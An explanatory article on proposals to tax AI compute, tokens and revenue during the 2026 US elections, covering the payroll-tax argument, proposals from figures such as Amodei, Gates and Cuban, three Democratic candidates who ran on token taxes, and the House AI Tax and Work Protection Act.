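# Taxing AI Compute as an Issue in the 2026 US Elections

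## What is a compute tax, and why did it reach the 2026 campaign?

A compute tax is a tax on the processing power used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Its supporters want to raise money for people who lose work to AI, and many also want to make replacing workers with AI slightly less attractive. For years, few people other than some economists were interested in the idea. In the spring of 2026, ahead of the US congressional elections of 3 November, investors, technology executives and then politicians took it up. Most of the politicians' proposals would tax the use of AI, the sales of companies that provide it, or the electricity its data centers consume, rather than computing power itself, but press reports often used one name for all of these.

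### Compute, tokens and what a tax can fall on

"Compute" is the AI industry's term for processing power. Most of it comes from specialised chips, chiefly graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies install by the thousand in data centers. AI developers need compute to train a model, a long calculation that sets the model's internal numbers before any customer pays to use it. They then need more each time someone uses the model. Hours of chip time are one way to measure both, and electricity use is a rougher one.

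AI companies usually bill customers by the token, a small piece of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. They count the tokens a model reads and writes and charge a price per million. Token counts are only loosely related to compute, because a large model needs far more chip time per token than a small one, and training uses enormous amounts of compute without producing any tokens for sale. A company would therefore owe a tax on chips while it was still building its model, but would owe a tax on tokens only once people were using it.

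Specialists define "compute tax" differently. The economists Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, an article for the Brookings Institution, use it for taxes on computational resources or AI hardware, and treat token taxes separately. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* defines it more narrowly, as a levy on the computing power that trains models. Another economist, Albrecht (2026), complains in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* that the phrase combines a tax on a stock, the chips and data centers a company owns, with a tax on a flow, the tokens or images they produce. It helps to call a tax on processing power a compute tax and a tax on tokens a token tax.

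AI could be taxed in many other ways. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a policy paper from Vanderbilt University, groups the options by who would have to pay. Five tax bases matter for the 2026 campaign.

| Tax base | How the tax works | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Chips or processing power | A charge on AI hardware or on hours of chip time | Data center operators; importers or exporters, if the tax is on chips crossing a border |
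| Tokens | A fraction of a cent per token, or a percentage of the token bill | AI companies, or the businesses and consumers who buy from them |
| Company revenue | A percentage of sales of AI services | AI companies |
| Data center electricity | A charge on the energy a data center uses | Data center operators |
| Company shares | A one-time transfer of stock to a public fund | AI companies, and through them their existing shareholders |

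The payer in the right-hand column sends the tax to the government, but others may bear some of the cost. A data center operator that owes a new electricity tax will try to charge the AI company more, the AI company will try to charge a law firm more, and the law firm's clients may end up paying part of the tax. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a tax of this kind on data center energy in May, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026).

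A tax paid in shares is harder to pass on. The company gives up stock instead of cash, so existing shareholders own a smaller fraction of it. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wanted a one-time 50% tax paid in shares, which would give the public a stake in the companies (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). His bill covers firms with more than $200 million in gross receipts from AI, according to Thomson Reuters.

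### The payroll tax argument

The case for taxing AI at all usually starts with how the US taxes labor. An employer pays a payroll tax of 7.65% on most wages, with 6.2% going to Social Security (the public pension) and 1.45% to Medicare (health insurance for older people). That is $4,590 a year on a $60,000 salary. If the employer instead buys an AI service that does the same job, it owes no payroll tax on the service. If it buys equipment, such as a robot or a server, it can usually deduct the whole price from its taxable profit in the first year rather than over the machine's life. *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans* (Pringle, 2026) quotes the Microsoft co-founder's conclusion: "The tax system nudges you toward replacing people with machines."

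The deduction is the weaker half of this argument. Employers also deduct wages immediately, so writing off a robot in the first year mostly puts it on the same footing as a worker. An employer that borrows to buy the robot can generally deduct the interest too, which favors the robot, but the clearest difference is the $4,590.

If the AI service costs $20,000 a year, the employer saves $44,590 by switching, but only about a tenth of that saving is tax, and the rest comes from the wage. A tax that cancelled the payroll advantage would therefore change the decision only where the worker and the machine cost nearly the same. Zak Kidd, the founder of an AI company, gave Fortune (2026) the example of a hotel that replaces a housekeeper at $28 an hour with a robot at $2. Kidd wants to tax each task the robot does to replace the lost tax revenue, not to save the housekeeper's job, and he acknowledges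 that the hotel would still save money.

When the $60,000 job goes, the government loses the employer's $4,590 payroll tax, the matching $4,590 from the worker's pay, and the worker's income tax. But the employer now has $44,590 more profit. At the full federal corporate rate of 21%, it would owe about $9,360 on that profit, slightly more than the two payroll payments together. How much revenue the government loses therefore depends a good deal on whether it collects tax on the profits. Ramzanali argues that it now collects very little. The leading AI developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025.

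Economists take the worry seriously, even if they dislike the remedy, because so much revenue is at stake. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that about three quarters of federal revenue comes from labor. The Congressional Budget Office expected $1.8 trillion from payroll taxes in 2026 and $404 billion from corporate taxes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). If income shifts from wages to corporate profits, the government will have to get much better at taxing profits or find another source of revenue. An AI tax is one candidate, though the payroll example doesn't by itself establish that it is a good one. The government could also cut the tax on wages.

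### From robots to tokens

Gates had made the same case in a February 2017 interview with the news site Quartz. He said that a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work pays tax on that income, so one would expect to tax a robot doing the same work "at a similar level" (Morris, 2017, *Bill Gates Says Robots Should Be Taxed Like Workers*). He was willing to slow automation deliberately because he expected machines to take over several kinds of work, such as driving and warehouse jobs, at about the same time. European Union legislators rejected a tax on robot owners that same month, the World Economic Forum (2017) noted, and former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers called Gates's version "protectionism against progress".

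A robot tax is hard to define because someone must decide what counts as a robot and how much human work it replaces. Use of the chatbots that followed a few years later is already measured in tokens, the unit AI companies use to sell their product. Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who introduced a token tax bill in the House of Representatives in August 2026, made this point in a New York Times interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, defines a token tax as a usage-based surcharge on running a model, due at the point of sale. The use of tokens for billing does not settle whether they are a sound unit for taxation.

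The first prominent version came from inside the AI industry. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. He suggested a "token tax" under which perhaps 3% of the revenue a company earns each time someone uses its model would go to the government for redistribution. Despite the name, this is a tax on revenue. He conceded that the tax was against his economic interest.

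Estimates of what a 3% tax might raise varied widely. Axios wrote of trillions of dollars if AI advanced as Amodei expected, but raising even $1 trillion at that rate would require about $33 trillion in sales, roughly the annual output of the US economy. Andrew Yang, the entrepreneur who ran for the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination promising a basic income for every adult, wrote more cautiously of billions.

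Amodei returned to the subject in January 2026 with a long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. By then he was arguing for taxation in general more than for a particular levy. He wrote, in a passage quoted by Roll Call, that extreme inequality would justify "a more robust tax policy on basic moral grounds", and he warned other billionaires that if they did not support a good tax policy, they would get a bad one "designed by a mob". Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* reported that in a separate post he raised the possibility of a basic income funded by "relevant companies" or by a higher tax on capital gains.

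Yang brought the 3% suggestion to a wider audience. In March 2026 he told CNBC that the country should stop taxing labor and start taxing AI. In *Tax the Bots*, a blog post about the interview, he credited Amodei with the idea and proposed spending the revenue on a basic income, among other things. He also asked who could object to taxing AI instead of people when one of the AI companies was requesting it.

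At the end of April, Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, proposed a variant in *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*. He called for a 10% surcharge on token charges, which he said would roughly match what employers pay in payroll taxes. (His 10% is higher than the 7.65% above; employers also pay unemployment insurance taxes, which vary by state.) Unusually, he wanted the government to collect the money now, reserve it by law for displaced workers, and decide later how to spend it, because he thought nobody yet knew which workers would need help or what kind. On the $20,000 AI service in the example, his surcharge would come to $2,000 and Amodei's levy to $600, both well below the $4,590 in payroll tax.

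### The Wall Street Journal's report

By this time people had new reasons to listen. In February 2026 US unemployment rose to 4.4%, and the payments company Block cut nearly half its staff, citing productivity gains from AI. In April the bank Goldman Sachs found that AI was reducing US payroll growth by 16,000 jobs a month, according to Moneywise's *'AI is going to gut white-collar employment'*. That is a small number in a workforce of more than 160 million, and most of the alarm was about future job losses. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that some companies were blaming AI for layoffs that had other causes.

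On 6 May the Wall Street Journal published "What Is a 'Compute Tax' and Why Is the Idea Gaining Traction?" (title as given in MIT's *Simon Johnson is quoted in this Wall Street Journal article*, 2026). According to a summary published the next day, PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026), the Journal used the phrase broadly, to cover both a tax on data center operators and a tax on businesses and consumers based on the tokens they use.

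Anton Korinek supplied the line that other writers repeated. Half a year earlier, he told the Journal, one would have heard of the idea "only in very select circles", and it had become "much more mainstream in the last three months". This was an observation about who was discussing the tax, and it's easy to mistake for an endorsement. In January he and Lockwood had compared a compute tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution", while accepting token taxes on consumers. Albrecht quotes him telling the Journal that a compute tax "would raise a little bit of money" without making a significant impact. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, which the Brookings article discloses.)

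Yang advocated for the tax, telling the Journal that "AI is going to gut white-collar employment" and that the taxes the biggest AI companies pay were "nowhere near commensurate" with the value AI would generate and capture. He wanted any new revenue to go directly to ordinary people rather than into the general budget.

Simon Johnson, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, was more cautious about the tax than some of his critics suggested. Michel's *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* quotes him calling it "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow down automation". Albrecht's shorter quotation leaves out "to consider". Other economists in the article objected that the tax would make useful applications more expensive, and Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford preferred to correct the existing imbalance between taxes on workers and on machines.

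The article's predictions about the election were limited to more discussion and more political pressure, which are fairly safe predictions for an election year. According to PYMNTS, economists told the Journal that politicians would face increasing pressure to offer concrete responses to anxiety about jobs. PYMNTS connected this to the 2026 elections and left open whether the result would be a compute tax, a change to existing taxes or something else. Business Report's *Economists are starting to ask whether AI should be taxed* describes the discussion as "likely to intensify ahead of the next election cycle", without naming a year. Neither summary contains a forecast that candidates would adopt a compute tax, that voters would demand one or that Congress would pass one.

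### From May to the ballot

Within about two weeks, Mark Cuban, an investor and television personality, proposed a federal tax of less than 50 cents per million tokens. Digital Today reported that commercial AI providers would pay the tax, while open-source models and AI run on people's own devices would be exempt. Cuban thought it could raise roughly $10 billion a year, according to Stocktwits' *Billionaire Mark Cuban Says Crypto's Biggest Players Now Want More Regulation* (2026).

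That estimate implies at least 20 quadrillion taxed tokens a year, yet the revenue is only about half a percent of what payroll taxes bring in. Unlike Weinberg's percentage, a flat charge is heaviest on the cheapest models. Fifty cents per million tokens adds 10% to the bill when a million tokens cost $5, and 50% when they cost $1.

On 18 May Bloomberg Government reported that nobody had yet formally introduced an AI tax bill in Congress. By the end of the month candidates in California and Michigan were campaigning on token taxes, and in August Casar and two colleagues introduced their bill.

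In the last week of that month, Gates returned to the subject in an essay, *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (Gates, 2026), which proposed taxing both tokens and robots. He expected the tax to slow the move away from human labor "a little" and to pay for retraining and a stronger safety net, and he wanted it to spare uses such as cheaper medicine and education. Economists had called his earlier idea wasteful, and he replied that a richer society could afford "a little inefficiency as the price for keeping people employed". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells many of the chips used for AI, disagreed with the proposal, although he told reporters he was "perfectly fine" with higher taxes on the very rich (Fortune, 2026).

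Press accounts differed on how prominent the issue was. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) wrote that the token tax had gained some traction, including on Wall Street. That same week, the New York Times's DealBook newsletter called how best to tax AI "a somewhat obscure debate among politicians and economists", almost four months after Korinek had called the idea mainstream. DealBook and Korinek can both be right if "mainstream" means mainstream among people who work on tax policy.

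How much these proposals could matter in 2026 also depended on when they appeared. American parties choose most of their candidates in primary elections, which each state holds on its own date. In 2026 the primaries ran from early March to September, and in the many districts that lean heavily towards one party, they effectively decided who won the seat. The Journal's article appeared after the primaries in Texas and North Carolina but before those in California (2 June), New York (23 June) and Michigan (4 August). When Gates published his essay, all but a few states had already chosen their nominees.

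The general election followed on 3 November. Voters filled all 435 House seats, 35 of the 100 Senate seats and 36 of the 50 governorships, along with most state legislatures. The presidency was not on the ballot, and Donald Trump's term runs until January 2029. The Constitution requires revenue bills to originate in the House, so a federal AI tax would have to start there, pass the Senate, and then either be signed by the president or win two-thirds of both chambers to override his veto. States can levy their own taxes, so a candidate for governor who promised a token tax would need only the state legislature's support to enact it.

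## Which candidates ran on a token tax, and how did they fare?

Three well-known Democratic candidates put a token tax in their 2026 platforms. Tom Steyer ran for governor of California, Alex Bores for a House seat in Manhattan and Mallory McMorrow for the Senate in Michigan. All three were out of their races by the end of July. None ran on a compute tax in the strict sense, although Bores also proposed changing the tax treatment of AI equipment, which comes fairly close.

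| Candidate | What the token tax would fall on | Rate | Where the money would go | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steyer, governor of California | Corporate AI use | "A fraction of a cent" per unit of data | A state wealth fund, partly for jobs for people displaced by AI | Third in the primary, 2 June |
| Bores, US House, New York's 12th district | Commercial AI use | "Modest" | Payments to the public, retraining, oversight of AI | Lost the primary, 23 June |
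| McMorrow, US Senate, Michigan | Companies' AI use | None given | Food aid and health coverage for poorer households | Withdrew in July |

### Steyer's wealth fund and jobs guarantee

Steyer, a billionaire who made his money running a hedge fund, had spent more than a decade on environmental causes and state politics before he ran for governor. He proposed taxing AI in a four-page technology plan released on 4 March, two months before the Wall Street Journal's article. DiFeliciantonio and Katzenberger (2026), in *Tom Steyer’s tech and AI plan*, noted that he was the first of the front-runners to offer details on the subject. They saw similarities to ideas from Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who had both suggested using the AI industry's profits to cushion job losses. According to press excerpts in the campaign's *Steyer Unveils AI Plan to Lead the Future, Protect Working Families*, businesses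 would pay a tax on their use of AI, and the state would spend the money on education, training, jobs and other investments.

On 8 May, less than four weeks before the primary, Steyer linked the tax to a jobs guarantee. In *A Jobs Guarantee for the AI Era*, Steyer (2026) promised to ask voters to approve a "token tax" on corporate AI use, at "a fraction of a cent for every unit of data processed". He gave no exact rate, and "a fraction of a cent" could mean anything from a trivial charge to hundreds of times the price of a token.

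Steyer also left it unclear who would owe the tax. "Corporate AI use" suggests the customer, such as a bank that buys a chatbot for its call center. But he would have charged for data "processed by Big Tech", and his campaign's *Tom Steyer Unveils “A Jobs Guarantee for the AI Era” Plan* uses "large AI companies" in place of "Big Tech". Both phrases suggest the seller. For most purchases this would make little difference, because the seller can add the tax to the bill. It would matter for a company that runs a freely available model on its own servers, because that company uses AI but no large AI company processes its data.

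Steyer preferred a ballot measure to an ordinary bill. A tax increase in California needs a two-thirds vote in each house of the legislature, while voters can generally pass a state tax by initiative with a simple majority. A ballot measure would also have let someone who liked Steyer but disliked the token tax vote for him in June and against the tax later.

The revenue would go into a Golden State Sovereign Wealth Fund. Steyer called this "a dedicated investment vehicle" in *It's Time for Big Tech to Stop Kissing Trump's Ring*, but the uses he listed are closer to a public works budget. A sovereign wealth fund usually buys shares and other assets and spends the returns, as Alaska's does with oil money. Steyer wanted to use the money for infrastructure, clean energy, housing, health care, education and social services, with part earmarked for modernizing the electrical grid, building homes,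 preventing wildfires and expanding parks. Every Californian "impacted by AI" would be able to get a good job with benefits. A new state agency would administer the investments and write rules to protect workers. He told The Nation (2026) that globalization had displaced millions of workers "with no plan for what comes next".

Steyer's job guarantee would be expensive. His campaign spoke of creating "hundreds of thousands" of jobs. If the state paid for 200,000 of them at $60,000 each, wages alone would cost $12 billion a year. Mark Cuban expected his flat charge on tokens to raise about $10 billion a year from the entire country. Private employers might have created some of Steyer's jobs, and the state could have used other money for the rest. Otherwise, his token tax would have required a much higher rate than Cuban's or far heavier use of AI.

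At a debate in the week he announced the guarantee, Steyer said of AI that "we absolutely need to own part of it", Common Dreams reported. A token tax wouldn't give the public any ownership. The state would collect more as usage grew, but it wouldn't gain directly from a rise in the companies' value, which is how most of the trillionaires he warned about would make their money.

He dismissed the idea that higher taxes on commercial property would drive businesses out of the state. "Nobody is moving Disneyland to Austin," he said, according to KQED. Servers are easier to move than a theme park, so a California token tax would also have to cover tokens produced in Texas or Nevada for customers in California.

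In California's primary for governor, candidates of all parties share one ballot, and the top two advance to November. Steyer came third, behind Xavier Becerra, a Democrat who had been state attorney general and US health secretary, and Steve Hilton, a Republican and former Fox News host. Becerra had 28.0% and Hilton 24.8% in the late but incomplete count in Critical Report's *Republican Steve Hilton and Democrat Xavier Becerra Lead Race for California Governor* (2026). With the vote this divided, a candidate could have many supporters and still miss the November ballot.

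Steyer had spent more than $200 million of his own money. In a concession letter quoted by Fox News, he blamed $55 million of opposition spending by corporations including Chevron, the utility PG&E and Meta. Only Meta is a major AI developer. Chevron and PG&E had other reasons to oppose Steyer, who had fought oil companies over ballot measures for years and wanted hefty taxes on the wealthy. An Associated Press story in Newsday (2026) points to a more ordinary cause. Eric Swalwell, a leading Democrat, left the race after an accusation of sexual assault, and Becerra quickly gathered endorsements from labor groups and Latino legislative leaders.

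Steyer's rival campaign claimed in May that Becerra had "no plan to tax AI companies or broadly share AI-generated wealth". That was at least partly out of date by August, when Becerra was considering whether the public should own shares in AI companies, though he wouldn't commit to the policy, according to CalMatters (2026). He won the governorship in November without having promised a token tax. Hilton's view on taxing AI is harder to find. CALÓ News covered a Politico event in Sacramento on 12 August where he and Becerra both discussed AI regulation, but Hilton's position on regulation is a poor guide to his position on tax.

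### Bores's AI dividend

Bores was a second-term member of the New York State Assembly and had once worked for the data analytics company Palantir. He was already known in AI policy for sponsoring the RAISE Act, a state law that requires developers of the most capable models to maintain safety standards. In February, Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026) described his first AI platform for Congress, which covered topics including children's safety, privacy, deepfakes, data centers and the workforce.

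In April Bores added the AI Dividend. In *AI Is Moving Fast*, an essay for the New York civic group Citizens Union, he compared it to fire insurance, which people buy without expecting their house to burn down. Payments would start only after a sustained fall in labor force participation, a squeeze on wages in the affected industries, or a rapid AI-driven rise in productivity without matching job growth. Bores wanted economic data to trigger the payments so that politicians could not choose the timing. But he gave no numerical thresholds, and whoever wrote them into law would be making much the same political choice in advance.

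Labor force participation would be slow to reflect job losses from AI. It is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, so a laid-off accountant would lower it only if she gave up looking. The rate also falls for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the ageing of the population, which has pulled the US rate down for about two decades. The unemployment rate would reflect the accountant's layoff almost at once, but Bores did not include it among his examples.

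Alex Bores's proposed AI dividend would be funded partly by a token tax on commercial AI use. His campaign described the tax in a policy memo as a "modest tax on AI consumption", according to Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth*. Bores called tokens "units of computation", which is only loosely true. He liked the tax because revenue would rise automatically as companies used more AI.

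A modest tax would pay a dividend far too small to replace a lost wage. If it raised the $10 billion a year that Cuban expected from his version, and the government divided all of it equally among the roughly 270 million adults in the US, each would get about $37 a year. Bores also wanted to spend some of the money on retraining and on the government's capacity to oversee AI, which would make the payments even smaller.

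Bores hoped that federal stakes in leading AI companies might supply it. The government would take these stakes as "out-of-the-money warrants". A warrant is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, and it is out of the money while that price is above the market price. If shares trade at $100 and the government holds warrants to buy them at $500, the warrants pay nothing unless the shares pass $500. If the shares reach $1,500, the government makes $1,000 on each warrant.

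According to Bores, the warrants would pay off only if the companies were "wildly successful at replacing human labor", which is when people would need the money most. But the shares would rise just as much if a company got rich by discovering drugs or by making existing workers more productive. That weakens the comparison with insurance, though it isn't a serious defect in a plan to share wealth, since the public would still profit. A company could also replace many workers and earn little because competition kept its prices low. The warrants would then be worthless when the dividend was due. Bores did not explain whether the government would pay for the warrants or require companies to hand them over.

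His remaining proposal was to change the tax code to make hiring cheaper and reduce companies' ability to depreciate AI investment, or deduct its cost, "when it leads to less work". At the 21% corporate rate, a profitable company that deducts $1 million of servers in the first year saves $210,000 in tax that year. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, it would save $42,000 a year. The total would be the same, but the company would have to wait for most of it. Chips and servers make up much of what AI companies depreciate, so the depreciation change was the closest any of the three candidates came to taxing compute.

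The "less work" condition would be difficult to apply. An insurer that replaces its claims staff with an AI service usually owns no AI servers, so it has nothing to depreciate. It deducts its monthly bill as an ordinary expense. The company that owns the servers may have thousands of customers and not know which of them have cut jobs. The rule would work best for a business that buys its own machines and replaces its own staff.

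Bores also did not make clear whether companies would start paying the token tax immediately or only once a trigger was met. Without a reserve like the one Gabriel Weinberg wanted to build in advance, Bores's fund would be nearly empty in the first months of the emergency it was meant for.

Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly, won the eight-way Democratic primary on 23 June, as Campbell and Wuthmann (2026) reported for Gothamist. Lasher had the backing of Governor Kathy Hochul and the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, for whom he had once worked. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reported that a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million for Lasher, while rival AI super PACs spent roughly $13 million for Bores and $8 million against him.

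Micah Lasher seems to have taken no position on taxing AI. His campaign's *Platform and Policies* covers subjects from child care to helicopter noise but has no section on AI. On taxes, he promised to repeal Trump's tax breaks for the rich and cited his bill to stop multinational companies from avoiding state taxes. When a guest at a fundraiser asked about AI, he replied that he had voted consistently to regulate it and that no big AI company supported him. The economist who hosted the fundraiser described it in Dollars & Sense's *The AI Safety War in My Back Yard*, which is openly sympathetic to Lasher. She also reported that Bores had voted against several of Lasher's AI bills, mostly because he thought them too broad. One of those bills called for a study of AI's effect on jobs in New York, the sort of information Bores's own dividend would have relied on.

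### McMorrow, and the rival who went further

McMorrow, a Michigan state senator, published her plan for jobs in late May, about ten weeks before the primary. Press accounts differ on how she would pay for it. According to Transformer's *Do voters care about existential AI risks?*, she wanted two charges. "Companies that automate away jobs" would pay into an AI Workforce Reinvestment Fund for retraining and apprenticeships. All companies that use AI would also pay a token tax to support SNAP and Medicaid, which help poor households pay for food and health care. NOTUS, which had the plan before its release, reported in *AI Is Scaring American Workers. Mallory McMorrow Sees An Opportunity* that the fund would draw on a new tax on large corporations' use of AI, and mentioned no other charge. Neither account includes a rate.

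A tax on AI use and a fee for automating jobs would fall on different companies. A clinic that used AI to write up its notes and kept all its staff would owe the token tax but not the fee. To collect the fee, the government would have to establish why each job had disappeared. McMorrow pointed to Acrisure, an insurance company in Grand Rapids that had just announced more than 2,000 layoffs and attributed them to its growing use of AI. A company that gave this reason would be easy to charge, but others would presumably call their layoffs a restructuring to avoid the fee. The companies that Altman accused of blaming AI for unrelated layoffs would also have a reason to blame something else.

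The fund would train people early in their careers for jobs that AI is unlikely to take, and McMorrow also wanted to expand unemployment benefits. She drew on Michigan's experience in the 1980s, when many car workers lost their jobs to globalization and automation. Spending the token tax revenue on SNAP and Medicaid makes some sense, because people who lose their jobs often need both. Officials also wouldn't have to decide whether each person had lost work to AI or to something else.

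McMorrow's jobs plan was one part of a larger AI agenda. In *The Senate Is Sleepwalking into AI Disaster*, she called for independent testing of the most powerful models and a national AI laboratory but did not propose a tax. MIRS's *McMorrow Wants Law That AI System Can't Kill Someone* (2026) quoted two outside experts, a former OpenAI safety leader and the founder of the AI Futures Project, who praised her proposals on oversight and transparency but did not discuss her proposed taxes.

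McMorrow was politically between Haley Stevens, a congresswoman backed by the party establishment, and Abdul El-Sayed, the most progressive of the three. She withdrew in July, about a month before the 4 August primary. Election officials had already printed and mailed absentee ballots, so she still received just over 61,000 votes. El-Sayed beat Stevens by a little over 14,000 votes in the unofficial count, according to Michigan Public's *McMorrow endorses former primary opponent Abdul El-Sayed, calls for unity*. McMorrow endorsed him the next day. Her votes were more than four times his margin, but she said her supporters had split almost evenly between the other two. If so, her absence from the ballot would have changed little.

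El-Sayed, who won the seat in November, also had a plan to tax AI. In May he was still talking mainly about data centers, and both Transformer and NOTUS contrasted his AI policy with McMorrow's. In June he published a much more radical plan than hers, though it is unclear whether he was responding to her. Abdul for Senate's *First, Do No Harm* (2026) endorses Bernie Sanders's proposal to transfer half the shares of the largest AI companies to the public, and adds an annual dividend for every American and public control of a majority of board seats. It also includes an "automation levy", defined as "a per-worker-equivalent tax on AI-driven automation". The proceeds would pay for free education and training, longer and higher unemployment benefits, insurance that covers part of the lost pay when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job, and loans to small businesses.

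The levy would tax the human work that AI replaces rather than tokens, so an employer whose software did the work of 40 clerks would pay for 40 clerks, however many tokens the software used. This tax base is closer to the purpose of taxing automation than a token count, but much harder to measure. If AI makes 100 employees 10% faster and the employer dismisses nobody, it is unclear whether the employer owes tax on ten workers or on none. Gates's robot tax had the same difficulty. El-Sayed gave neither a rate nor a way to measure the work replaced. He also wanted the government to control access to chips and track them, but for safety rather than to raise revenue.

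Democrats who disliked all this had an alternative in Stevens, who mostly avoided the subject of AI on the campaign trail. In the House, she promoted bills to encourage the use of AI, including one to help small businesses adopt it.

### Who else belongs on the list

It is unclear whether Luke Bronin, who challenged the Democratic congressman John Larson in Connecticut, supported a token tax. In February he told Axios (*Democrats run on AI policy in 2026*, 2026) that he wanted tax policies that would spread the wealth AI creates, along with retraining and investment in education and infrastructure. He could have meant a token tax, but a higher tax on capital gains would fit that description equally well. The same article describes Evan Turnage, who ran against the Democratic congressman Bennie Thompson in Mississippi, as interested in how the government should regulate AI, but does not mention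 him proposing a tax.

Vichal Kumar, a public defender who ran for Congress in New York's 7th district, is another uncertain case. Shortly before the primary, he published a federal AI plan that covered data centers and worker displacement, among other subjects, according to The American Bazaar (2026). A plan for displacement need not include a tax on AI, so he doesn't belong on the list without a clearer commitment.

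Among sitting members of Congress, Greg Casar, who led the House bill, argued in The American Prospect for a token tax that would slow job losses and pay for a public jobs program. Senators Ron Wyden, Elizabeth Warren and Sanders proposed other AI taxes, but none of them was up for re-election in 2026.

The list of three is probably incomplete. NOTUS wrote in May that taxing corporations' use of AI had "grown in popularity among some Democratic candidates", which suggests more than a handful. About 500 congressional seats and governorships are up for election, and many of the primaries have several candidates, so a token tax proposal on a minor candidate's website could easily go unnoticed. State legislative candidates are even harder to check.

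The closest thing to a full survey of candidates was a questionnaire from Public First Action, an Anthropic-backed group that favors AI safeguards. The group asked candidates for the House, the Senate, governor and attorney general about subjects including transparency, children's safety, the workforce and national security, but Axios did not list taxation among them. The proportion of all candidates who supported a token tax is therefore unknown, and Steyer, Bores and McMorrow are best seen as the prominent cases.

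### Did the tax cost them votes?

Accounts of the three defeats emphasize factors other than the token tax. NOTUS's report on the New York result focuses on AI regulation and super PACs and does not mention the tax. Michigan Public named US support for Israel as a defining issue between El-Sayed and Stevens, and reported that the pro-Israel lobbying group AIPAC spent nearly $30 million supporting Stevens. In California, other factors included Swalwell's exit and the corporate money. Pollsters don't seem to have asked primary voters in any of the three races whether the tax affected their choice, and without such polling it's hard to separate the tax's effect from that of a candidate's other positions.

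The timing makes the results even less informative. California counties mail ballots to every registered voter about a month before an election, so Steyer's jobs guarantee appeared just after the ballots for the June primary had gone out. Of the 9.4 million people who voted, 8.4 million did so by mail, according to the California Secretary of State (2026). Some of these mail voters will have voted before hearing of the guarantee, though Steyer's March plan already included a tax on AI use. McMorrow left the race about six weeks after publishing her plan, and many who voted for her may not have known she had left.

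Bores's campaign comes closest to a fair test of the token tax's appeal to voters, because he announced the dividend two months before the vote and stayed in the race. But voters knew him mainly for sponsoring an AI safety law and because part of the industry wanted to defeat him. "I didn't get in this race to make a point about AI," he told supporters on the night he lost. Someone who voted for Lasher may have disliked Bores's token tax or simply trusted Nadler's recommendation.

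Worry about AI doesn't prove that voters support a token tax either. In Elk Rapids, in a Michigan county that Donald Trump had won by more than 24 points, a Presbyterian minister told McMorrow that "the greatest replacement is artificial intelligence". She was asking about billionaires and the theft of data, and a token tax is only one of many possible answers. El-Sayed's victory is slightly better evidence of what voters will tolerate, since he promised an automation levy, half ownership of the leading AI companies and a majority on their boards, and still won a close statewide primary.

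## How would the token tax bill in the House work?

The AI Tax and Work Protection Act (H.R. 10044) sets exact rates, which Steyer, Bores and McMorrow never did for their token taxes. Large AI companies would pay 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their AI revenue, whichever is more. Both rates would rise with unemployment, and the government would spend the money on creating jobs.

Greg Casar of Texas introduced the bill on 6 August 2026. He chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, the main group of left-wing Democrats in the House. Two other Democrats, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Sara Jacobs of California, joined him as sponsors. The long title of U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) describes the levy as "a tax on artificial intelligence token usage", which is slightly misleading because most companies would pay more under the bill's charge on revenue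 than under its charge on tokens.

### Who would pay

The tax would apply to companies that develop, modify or sell access to a foundation model, according to *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by the legislation tracker PRIA. A foundation model is a large model, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, that customers can adapt to many tasks. Some research and nonprofit uses would be exempt. A law firm that subscribes to a chatbot would not owe the tax, but its subscription might cost more.

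AI services are often resold, which could make the total tax higher than the stated rate. Suppose a developer sells $100 of access to a cloud company, which resells it for $120. If both owe 3% of their revenue, the government collects $3 from the developer and $3.60 from the cloud company, or 5.5% of the final price. PRIA mentions no credit for tax paid at the earlier stage. The Treasury, which would write the detailed rules with the Commerce and Labor departments, would have to decide early whether to allow one.

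The bill has a separate rule for open-weight models. Their developers publish the numbers that make them work, so anyone can download the models and run them on their own machines, often without a sale to tax. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), the sponsors' announcement from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, says the tax would fall on the company that deploys the model, but only if that company uses it "to reduce workforce costs".

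An insurer that ran a downloaded model to replace its claims staff would owe the tax, but one that ran the same model to detect fraud might not. If the insurer bought access to a commercial model instead, the seller would owe the tax for either use. Jacobs described the bill as taxing "certain uses of AI, especially when they lead to job cuts". This fairly describes the rule for downloaded models, but the tax on commercial models is the same whether or not anyone loses a job.

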